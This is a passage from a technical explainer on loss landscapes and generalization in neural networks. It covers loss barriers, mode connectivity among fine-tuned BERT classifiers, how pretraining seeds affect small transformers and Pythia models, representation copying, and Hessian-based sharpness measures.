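4. At each proportion, subtract the same mixture of the two original losses. The largest excess is the loss barrier:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ_α) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If two networks have losses of 0.40 and 0.44 and the network made by averaging their weights has a loss of 0.70, the barrier is at least 0.28. Networks with almost no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) traces this term to work by Frankle and colleagues in 2020. Researchers often say that such networks lie in the same basin.

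A barrier can also separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons returns |x| if their incoming weights are 1 and −1 and their outgoing weights are both 1, because one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. The average of the two networks has incoming weights of 0, so it always returns 0. If the test inputs are 1 and −1, both with the label 1, and the loss is mean squared error, each original network has a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1.

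The usual correction is to reorder the neurons of one network to match the other before mixing them. One method searches for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Another pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. In the example, a single swap makes the networks identical and removes the barrier. Real networks have too many possible orders to try them all, so the best order might leave a smaller barrier than the one that remains after a search.

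This matters because differences in neuron order might explain most barriers. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard batch-by-batch training method, have no barrier between them once their neurons are put in the right order. Several studies of image classifiers supported the conjecture.

### Two basins among the fine-tuned classifiers

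Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, interpolated between the 100 BERT classifiers that McCoy and colleagues had trained. They started with the five most accurate and the five least accurate on HANS pairs that break the word-overlap rule. The loss stayed low between classifiers in the same group, but usually rose between a good classifier and a bad one. They measured this loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the rise was visible without any HANS sentences.

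To compare all 100, they used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks. It can detect rises that the ordinary barrier misses. If the loss along a line runs 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30, 0.50, the barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.15, the height of the rise between the two dips.

A clustering program that used these gaps as distances put 88 classifiers in one group and 12 in the other. Mean accuracy on the HANS pairs was 30.1 per cent in the larger group and 9.6 per cent in the smaller, both well below chance. The two basins correspond to different imperfect rules. Classifiers in the larger group tended to accept a hypothesis because it was a complete phrase of the premise, which requires some sensitivity to sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated sentences more like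 unordered collections of words.

The 12 classifiers had a mean accuracy of 83.9 per cent on MNLI, compared with 84.4 for the others. The difference is only about 49 pairs in 9,815, but it is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, so the 12 may simply have been worse overall. Juneja and colleagues argue against this by noting that the groups overlap less on HANS than on MNLI. They also point out that classifiers that did better on the HANS pairs testing the phrase shortcut tended to do worse on MNLI, which general quality would not explain.

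This is a good answer for MNLI, but the other tasks give mixed support. In spotting duplicate questions, the two groups differed more clearly on ordinary test data than on the stress test. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, one classifier out of 48 was separate from the rest. It had the best score on unfamiliar sentences, which fits the theory but is a result from only one network.

Group membership also only roughly predicts how any one classifier behaves. HANS accuracy within the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points, and members near the boundary behaved more like the other group. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes splitting the classifiers by HANS accuracy and by connectivity as essentially equivalent, which is too strong given this variation.

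Differences in neuron order do not seem to explain the barriers. When the researchers searched for a better order within BERT's attention heads, the best match they found was the original order, probably because all 100 classifiers started from the same pretrained weights. Sharpness predicted HANS accuracy poorly. Grouping classifiers by the distance between their weights worked about as well as grouping them by the convexity gap.

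### Connectivity and mechanism

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) proposed a more general link between barriers and rules. They describe a model's mechanism by its invariances, which are the changes to the input that do not raise its loss. For example, a model is invariant to backgrounds if replacing the background of every photograph does not raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they have the same invariances. The team conjectures that if no reordering or other symmetry removes the barrier between two solutions, their mechanisms differ.

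Lubana and colleagues prove this claim only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, though *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity* describes it as proved. For larger networks they rely on experiments. In one, they added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten kinds of object, and placed the box so that its position indicated the correct label. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. Straight lines between the two kinds of network crossed a loss barrier, even after the neurons were reordered.

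The team then fine-tuned box-reading networks on images without boxes, varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a small or medium rate, the new networks usually stayed linearly connected to the old ones and still relied on the box whenever it was present. With a large rate, a barrier appeared between the old and new networks, and the new ones learned to ignore the box.

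These results suggested a new fine-tuning method. It adds one loss term that pushes up the loss on the line back to the original network, and another that makes the network's representations similar with and without the box. The table gives accuracies for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60 per cent of images:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate (%) | New method (%) |
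|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| Box in the correct position | 98.7 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 17.5 | 73.4 |
| Correct box, unrelated photograph | 90.1 | 8.8 |

The two networks are about equally accurate on images without a box, but adding a misleading box greatly reduces one network's accuracy and barely affects the other's. The method's success is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seems, because the second loss term directly trains the network to ignore the box. However, the researchers found that the method needed both loss terms to work well.

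### Early perturbations and other optimisers

Seeds affect training throughout, because they set the order of the data. To isolate the effect of a single disturbance, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and added a little noise to the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same batches in the same order and measured the barrier between them at the end.

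For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, only noise about a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier.

Reordering the neurons did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues argue that the networks had therefore learned different functions, though they accept that a better search might find an order that does lower them. Networks with higher barriers between them also had less similar representations, and averaging the predictions of less similar networks gave better accuracy in this experiment, both of which support their argument. But Kwok and colleagues did not test which image features each network used, so the networks could follow the same general rule and disagree only on scattered individual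 images.

Pretrained networks were far less sensitive, which fits the finding that only 12 of the 100 BERT classifiers ended in the smaller basin. But on two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers after fine-tuning.

The choice of training method also affects barriers. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method on four kinds of small network trained on images of handwritten digits. The quasi-Newton method uses the whole training set at once and estimates the curvature of the loss to choose each step. When they stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two methods reached similar losses, but the quasi-Newton solutions had higher barriers between them than the SGD solutions did in three of the four kinds of network. The exception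 was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

These barriers are not directly comparable with those in the BERT studies, which measured loss along straight lines. Yu and Morozov searched for the lowest curved path between two solutions and recorded the highest loss on it. Their results show that networks with similar test loss can be more or less isolated from one another. They ran no stress tests, so the results don't show whether the isolated networks follow different rules.

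### When a barrier is evidence of a different rule

A barrier between two networks with separate random initial weights is very weak evidence if nobody has tried to reorder the neurons. A barrier that remains after a good search for a matching order is stronger evidence, but the search may have missed the right order. Rescaled weights can also cause a barrier. Averaging the two equivalent ReLU neurons described earlier, one with weights of 1 and 1 and the other with 100 and 0.01, gives weights of 50.5 and 0.505, which multiply a positive input by about 25.5 instead of 1. Lubana and colleagues think this rescaling matters little for networks trained with SGD.

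Barriers between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are more informative, because their neurons start out in the same order. But Juneja and colleagues found barriers of similar size among classifiers built on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, even though these classifiers did not clearly divide into groups and did much better on HANS. The RoBERTa classifiers may differ in some way that HANS does not test, but if any untested difference counts, no barrier could refute the conjecture. For a fair test, researchers have to specify the relevant changes to the input in advance.

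The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence, because two solutions can rely on different features and still have no barrier between them. In the two-weight network with duplicate features described earlier, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rely on different features, yet every mixture of them has zero loss. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and expect them where two mechanisms are about equally complex.

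A continuous path of low loss can join two solutions even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Lubana and colleagues state that, in a large enough network, such a path exists between any two solutions, whatever their mechanisms. Juneja and colleagues found such a path between a BERT classifier from each group. The loss on MNLI stayed almost constant along it, while the loss on the HANS pairs rose to a peak between the two ends.

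## 278 transformers that differ only in their random seed

The 100 BERT classifiers started from the same pretrained weights and diverged during fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) instead pretrained 278 small transformers with different seeds, then fine-tuned them all on the same task. The final pretraining losses were within a 5 per cent band, but accuracy on a new kind of question after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park also altered the models' internal representations, which tests the cause more directly than comparing finished models.

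### A map that the text never shows

The design comes from Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). The training text describes real cities, each identified by an arbitrary code. A typical line, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", gives the distance between two cities. Park used seven tasks to generate the lines: distance, angle, compass direction, triangle area, perimeter, whether a city lies inside a figure, and whether two line segments cross. Yang and Park also used seven geometric tasks, on 5,175 cities. Half of their examples introduced invented cities and stated their coordinates, but no line gave the coordinates of a real city. A model can predict the answers efficiently only if it works out from many geometric facts where the cities lie relative to one another.

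Each model had six layers and trained for 656,000 steps. For every city, the researchers recorded the activations after the fifth layer and treated them as the model's representation of that city. Since they knew the true map, they could compare these representations with it.

The fine-tuning task was new to the models. Given four cities, a model had to state the signed angle between the line from city 1 to city 2 and the line from city 3 to city 4. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. Yang and Park divided the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world. During fine-tuning, all four cities in a question came from the same group, while the test questions mixed cities from both groups.

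Mixing is hard because a model can have an accurate map of each group without the two maps being aligned. Suppose its map of the Americas is turned by 40 degrees relative to its map of the rest of the world. Every angle between two lines within the same group is still right, but the angle between a line in Brazil and a line in India is wrong by 40 degrees. Fine-tuning within groups never penalises this error.

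Random guessing scores 0.06 on the mixed questions, and giving the same answer every time scores at most 0.10. The researchers counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization, a threshold just above the highest score among models whose pretraining text never related the two groups.

### The spread at equal loss

Most of the 278 models failed on mixed questions, where 216 scored no more than 0.205, 47 between 0.205 and 0.30, 12 between 0.30 and 0.40, and three at least 0.40. Nearly all the models learned the task within the groups, where the median accuracy was 0.89.

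Pretraining loss correlated at −0.41 with accuracy on mixed questions, which means it explained 17 per cent of the variance. It was little help in finding the best models. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two scored above 0.30, compared with an average of 1.5 in a random selection of 27. With counts this small, the result would also fit low-loss models being two or three times as likely as average to score above 0.30.

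A 5 per cent band may be wider than it sounds, because much of this loss comes from the random choice of cities, which no model can predict. A city chosen at random from 5,175 has ln 5,175 = 8.55 nats of uncertainty, so the two codes in the distance example contribute about 17 nats to a line of 24 characters, or 0.71 nats per character. If the loss is averaged over every character, a band of about 0.05 nats around a loss of 0.96 could cover a large part of the avoidable error.

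Yang and Park ran a stricter test that largely answers this objection. For 266 of the seeds, they took the copy saved when the held-out loss first reached 0.960 (±0.005) and fine-tuned it for half the usual time. Accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453, and it correlated at 0.84 with the results from the finished models. Models that reached this loss in fewer steps did somewhat better (a correlation of −0.38 between steps and accuracy), so learning speed predicts some of the variation in accuracy that the loss at one moment does not.

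The sevenfold range also overstates how much two typical seeds differ, because it compares the best and worst of 278 models, and the worst are near chance. Each score is the highest that the model reached during fine-tuning, which inflates all the scores. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned ten times, the standard deviation between pretraining seeds was 0.036, so two randomly chosen models would typically differ by about 0.04. Even so, the pretraining seed explained 74 per cent of the variance in this sample, and the fine-tuning seed explained much less.

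To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, the researchers combined the initial weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine and pretrained a model with each of the 90 combinations. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights worked with other data orders, or how well its data order worked with other initial weights. An experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* suggests why. Multiplying one initial weight of an image classifier by 1.001 eventually changed 5.14 per cent of its predictions, compared with 5.19 per cent for a new seed. If the transformers are equally sensitive, each combination behaves like a new seed, and nobody could pick a good seed in advance by studying its initial weights and data order separately.

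### Supplying the true map

Yang and Park suspected that the seed matters because it determines the representation a model forms in pretraining. They found little support for this in simple summaries of the representations, whose correlations with accuracy on mixed questions were at most 0.16. They found a better predictor by measuring how accurately a linear readout could recover the answer to the angle task from a model's activations before any fine-tuning. Of the 15 models that scored above 0.30, 7 were in the top tenth by this measure.

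To test the cause, the researchers gave some models each city's true coordinates. A learned linear function turned the two coordinates into 128 numbers, which the researchers added to the model's activations at the end of the city's code. They did this in every layer after the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Mean accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

This change gives a model both a consistent marker for each city and the correct geometry. The control shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that each city had a fixed marker but the wrong position. Models with shuffled coordinates scored 0.87 within groups and 0.17 on mixed questions, no better than models with no added coordinates, so the benefit came from the geometry.

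These models used a separate version of the setup with eight pretraining tasks, so their scores are not comparable with those of the 278. A perfect map is enough for good generalization, but this does not establish the hypothesis, because the differences between seeds might still have some other cause.

### Copying a representation and copying outputs

A closer test of the hypothesis is to move a representation from one ordinary model to another, which the researchers call representation distillation. It needs a teacher that generalizes well and a recipient that does not. An extra loss measures the distance between their fifth-layer activations, h₅, on the same text x:

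‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

The recipient first trains on ordinary pretraining text with this loss, which pulls its activations towards the teacher's. It then learns the angle task with the extra loss still active. For comparison, the researchers trained the same recipients to match the teacher's output probabilities for the next character, on the same text for the same number of steps.

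| Treatment | Recipient A, mixed questions | Recipient B, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Copying outputs, with five times the weight on that loss | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Copying outputs made the models' predictions more alike. The KL divergence between recipient and teacher fell from 0.060 to 0.026 for recipient A and from 0.095 to 0.021 for recipient B. But accuracy on mixed questions stayed near chance.

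Copying the representation was not enough. When the researchers copied it and then fine-tuned without the teacher, recipient A reached 0.20 before falling to 0.13, while recipient B reached only 0.10. The scores passed 0.205 only when the teacher's activations remained a target throughout fine-tuning. Some of the gain may come from this continued training to match the teacher rather than from a better starting point.

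The failure of output copying shows that testing a model's current behaviour can miss differences in what it can learn next. The recipients learned to imitate the teacher's outputs on pretraining text, and pretraining loss depends only on a model's outputs on that text. An evaluator comparing recipient and teacher on such text would find them increasingly similar, with no sign that only the teacher could learn to generalize. Asking the angle questions directly would not have revealed the difference either, because every model was at chance before fine-tuning.

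A behavioural test can still find the difference. The researchers discovered the spread with such a test, by fine-tuning a copy of the model and giving it mixed questions. The recipients also imitated the teacher imperfectly, and only on pretraining text. Nielsen and colleagues proved, for a related class of models, that two models can have very different representations even when the remaining KL divergence between them is small.

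### Groups that never met in pretraining

In another experiment, the pretraining text never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, so it only weakly constrained how the two maps fit together. In 30 fine-tuning runs from models pretrained on this text, accuracy on mixed questions never exceeded 0.20.

The researchers later gave such models the missing information by training them on examples that related the two groups, drawn from all seven pretraining tasks. None of the 25 runs that followed on the angle task passed the threshold. But when a model with separate maps copied the representation of a teacher trained on mixed text, its accuracy rose from 0.080 to 0.320. Copying the same teacher's outputs gave an accuracy of 0.078.

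The knowledge of how the groups fit together came from the teacher, which had learned it from text. Surprisingly, similar text had little effect after pretraining, possibly because representations settle early in training. In Park's earlier experiments, the models' representations were nearly fixed after the first 15 per cent of training, although the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. A falling loss therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is still improving its map.

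### Limiting changes to the representation

Models with poor maps still learned the angle task within groups. Yang and Park proposed that these models learned it by reshaping their representations to fit the fine-tuning examples. Consistent with this, models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to do worse on mixed questions (correlation −0.40).

To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned every model again with a penalty for moving its fifth-layer activations away from their recent values. They updated the target at intervals, so the representation could still change slowly. Most models had previously scored near the top of the scale on accuracy within groups, but with the penalty, scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. The correlation between accuracy within groups and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. This gives developers who have no examples of the unfamiliar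 inputs a way to look for models that will generalize to them.

In a version with a fixed target, the limit made one model with a good representation forget less of the distance task, reducing its error from 435 to 183 map units, but three other models forgot as much as before. Too strong a limit also prevented good models from learning the new task.

Limited fine-tuning identified which representations were worth copying better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Each of 274 models served as the teacher of one recipient, and the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's accuracy after limited fine-tuning. In a smaller test with 29 teachers and three recipients, the gains correlated at −0.21 with the teachers' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. This complicates the explanation of the original spread from 0.07 to 0.50, because that spread comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which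 poorly measures the quality that passed from teacher to recipient.

### Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on about 300 billion tokens of English text. Ten versions with different seeds are available at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights.

The fine-tuning text described 400 invented people, 60 cities and 20 countries. It stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 people, it also included questions about which country the person lived in. The test used the same question for the other 160 people, so a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.05. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones.

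The table gives results for three weak recipients. The control in the middle column penalises changes to the recipient's own representation and uses no teacher. The scores for the larger model are averages over two teachers.

| Recipient and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Own representation as target | Teacher's representation as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 of 12 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
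| Pythia-410M, weakest seed, layer 22 of 24 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-410M, another weak seed, layer 22 of 24 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Copying the teacher's outputs failed again. The student matched the teacher on 92 to 96 per cent of next tokens, but its accuracy remained close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Copying helped only in specific settings, and copying from early layers gave no benefit over the control. The researchers first searched layers 8 and 12 of the larger model with heavier weights on the copying loss, and they tried deeper layers and lighter weights only after that search never beat the control. One of the two larger teachers had scored just 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range. Its success as a teacher fits the earlier finding that ordinary scores do not identify the best representations.

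### Other studies with many pretraining seeds

Most of the Pythia seeds come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine training runs at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable and benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, but two of the ten runs with 410 million weights had sudden loss spikes and unusually low final accuracy. Yang and Park do not say which seeds they chose as weak recipients. If they included either unstable run, the problem would already have been visible in its training loss, and the result would be weaker evidence about models with equal loss.

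Models with similar benchmark scores also gave different answers. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent. Linguistic information such as parts of speech was about equally easy to read from the representations of different seeds. This is compatible with the city experiments, because two models can arrange the same information in ways that are not equally useful for a new task.

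*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of 25 pretraining seeds, found a difference that depends more directly on representations. The researchers left each BERT model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its representations to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was 62.6 per cent, give or take 1.2 points, but gender bias, measured as the correlation between how the classifier treated 60 occupations and the actual share of women and men in them, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

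Sellam and colleagues trained the small classifier five times for each seed because its training added some randomness. The seeds' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed had no effect. They also fine-tuned the models on MNLI and found that accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. The models in these comparisons were matched on accuracy rather than loss, but the results show that the pretraining seed has lasting effects in a widely used model.

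The seed may hardly matter to someone whose inputs resemble the training data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan found that most of the variation in test accuracy between image classifiers, and between fine-tuned BERT models, came from the particular test set. Across 60,000 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If each classifier's errors on separate images were independent, the limited size of the test set alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points. After subtracting the variances, the real variation between runs has a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points. For ImageNet, a larger image collection, Jordan estimates 0.034 points.

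On three sets of images unlike ImageNet's training images, such as sketches, the variation was between 0.18 and 0.26 points. That is five to eight times as large, which supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs expose hidden differences. It is still far smaller than the spread among the city models, but Jordan did not fine-tune these classifiers on a new task.

More varied training data might also reduce the effect of the seed. Park found that models trained on two or three tasks had more similar representations than models trained on one, even when the two models shared no tasks. Training on more tasks also reduced the variation between seeds. The 278 models still had very unequal results after training on seven tasks, but ordinary language involves many more kinds of relation than a map does. Copying a representation can help a real language model, as it did with Pythia. We don't yet know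 whether seeds matter as much in much larger models.

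## Language models with equal loss and different curvature

Yang and Park had to fine-tune and test all 278 of their transformers to find out which would generalize. Measuring the pretrained network alone would take far less work. One candidate measure is curvature, or how steeply the loss rises around a solution. Liu and colleagues found that among language models with nearly the same pretraining loss, those with lower curvature did better on later tasks. Other tests of the idea have given mixed results, partly because curvature depends on how a network's weights are scaled as well as on what the network computes.

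### The Hessian of a two-weight network

At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, so the second derivatives determine how fast the loss rises nearby. For a network with d weights they form a d × d matrix, the Hessian H. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. If the weights move from the minimum by a small vector δ, the loss rises by about

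½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions along which a step of length ε raises the loss by ½ε²λ, where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. The top eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. Dividing the trace by d gives the average curvature over random directions, which indicates how much random noise in the weights would raise the loss.

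The smallest useful example is a network with one ReLU neuron, incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂. Its only training example is the input 1 with the right answer 1. For positive w₁, half the squared error is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function, which returns x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The Hessian at such a pair has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of solutions, where the loss does not change.

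| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for positive x | Top eigenvalue | Loss after adding 0.01 to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 0.00005 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 0.005 |

### Estimating curvature in a large network

A network with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. A program can still multiply the Hessian by any vector v, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v:

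Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε

This takes two gradient computations, and two standard methods need nothing else.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, scales the result back to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, a vector with equal components in the two directions reaches a ratio of 20 to 1 after one round, 400 to 1 after two and 8,000 to 1 after three. The vector soon points almost exactly in the direction of highest curvature, and the factor by which H stretches it is the top eigenvalue.

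Random probes estimate the trace of H. A probe z is a vector whose entries are each +1 or −1, chosen by coin flips. The off-diagonal entries of H cancel on average in zᵀHz, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries, the trace. At the solution (1, 1), the probe (1, 1) gives 4 and the probe (1, −1) gives 0, so their average is the trace, 2. At (10, 0.1), the same probes give 102.01 and 98.01, and their average is again the trace, 100.01.

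For language models, Liu and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian without computing second derivatives. They drew a token from the model's predicted probabilities for a context, computed the gradient of that token's log-probability, and squared the gradient's length. The average over many draws is the estimate. The method works because the probabilities add up to 1 for any weights, so their second derivatives add up to zero and drop out of the average. For example, suppose a model of a coin gives heads a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), with θ = 0. The gradient of the log-probability is ½ for heads and −½ for tails, so its square is always ¼, which equals the second derivative of the cross-entropy.

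The shortcut measures the trace of the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. This trace equals the trace of the Hessian if the model's probabilities are the true ones, but is only a proxy for it if the model fits its data less well.

### Flat minima and generalization

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalize well, because a network at a flat minimum still works when its weights are written with low precision. A solution that needs fewer bits is simpler, and simpler models tend to overfit less. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues made the idea prominent with their experiments in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks in two ways, with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches containing a tenth of the training data, until the loss stopped improving.

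The sharpness score measures how much the training loss can rise when each weight w moves by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). It is the highest loss found within those limits minus the original loss, as a percentage of 1 plus the original loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch (%) | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0 / 97.8 | 1.2 / 205 |
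| Fully connected, speech | 64.0 / 59.5 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 / 77.3 | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 / 87.3 | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 / 46.5 | 29.9 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 / 57.8 | 12.8 / 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98 per cent in every case. The large-batch solutions were 9 to 220 times sharper than the small-batch ones and always less accurate on test data, but they were steep in only a few directions, perhaps 5 per cent of the space. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do so.

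These networks had similar training accuracy but different test accuracy. The experiment therefore compares the expected loss of networks that fit the training data, and it cannot show what curvature indicates about networks with equal expected loss.

Besides noise, batch size changes the number of updates in each pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, a batch of a tenth of the data allows 10 updates per pass, compared with almost 200 for a batch of 256. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments in which the accuracy gap came from the smaller number of updates and disappeared when researchers adjusted that number. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) also points out that small-batch training ended farther from the initial weights, a difference Keskar and colleagues had noted briefly.

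### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that a ReLU network's curvature can change while its function stays the same. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α, as in the move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), leaves the function and its expected loss unchanged but multiplies the curvature along the divided weights by α². They also proved that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, and any number M, there is a network that computes the same function and whose Hessian has a top eigenvalue of at least M, so every flat solution that generalizes well has a sharp counterpart that generalizes equally well.

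Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so ignoring a few steep directions doesn't help. Measuring the volume of the surrounding region where the loss is almost constant doesn't help either. The curve of equivalent solutions never ends, so this volume is infinite for every minimum and all of them count as equally flat. Curvature also depends on the choice of units. The loss ½θ² has curvature 1, but substituting θ = 10η turns it into 50η², which has curvature 100.

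Solutions with the same curvature can also behave differently. The earlier network with duplicate features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has the same Hessian at every solution, but the solutions give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats the rescaling objection as a critical limitation of the flat-minima hypothesis. The objection rules out curvature alone as a cause of generalization, because rescaling a network can change its curvature without changing how well it generalizes. Curvature may still help predict generalization among networks produced by ordinary training, which have not been deliberately rescaled. Dinh and colleagues accept that researchers had observed such a relationship.

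### Measures that adjust for scale

The box that Keskar and colleagues used already partly adjusts for scale, because it lets larger weights move farther. In the two-weight example, the top eigenvalue is 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), but their measure is only about 9 times as large.

In 2021, Kwon and colleagues completed the adjustment with adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move strictly in proportion to its size. For small movements, this amounts to replacing each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian with Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. At every solution of the two-weight example, all four entries become 1, so the top eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for the same reason, the main rescalings in current image networks and transformers leave adaptive sharpness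 unchanged.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's final scores. If the classifier already gets every training example right, multiplying those scores by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident, which lowers both its cross-entropy and its adaptive sharpness without changing any answer. A further correction divides the scores by their spread before measuring sharpness.

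Even after the effect of scale is removed, curvature doesn't determine which solution is better. For the duplicate features, with inputs whose mean square is 1, the adjusted top eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂². It is 0.5 for the even split and 1 for (1, 0), so the even split is flatter by this measure. But it is the better solution only if both features matter on unfamiliar inputs.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same dependence on the data in simple models where each effective coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. With a suitable adjustment, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, which is small for sparse solutions. Worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|, which is small if the coefficients are evenly spread. In 200 such models trained on a task whose true solution was sparse, average-case sharpness had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, but average-case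 and worst-case sharpness could rank the models in opposite orders.

### Step size and the edge of stability

Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. Near a minimum with curvature a, one step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot by more each time. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on curvature is 20. A small error in the steepest direction at (1, 1) shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, but at (10, 0.1) each step multiplies it by about −9. Ordinary training with this step size would therefore stay only at the flatter minimum, (1, 1).

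Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that real networks reach this limit during training. They trained networks with gradient descent, using the whole training set at every step, and tracked the top eigenvalue. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, and the training loss jumped up and down from step to step. Over longer periods the loss kept falling, while the top eigenvalue stayed at or just above 2/η.

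In one run, the researchers used a step size of 2/200 until the curvature levelled off near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The curvature immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300, which shows that the step size had been limiting it. With extremely small steps, the top eigenvalue of one image network rose from 6.3 to 2,228. Steps that small make training impractically slow.

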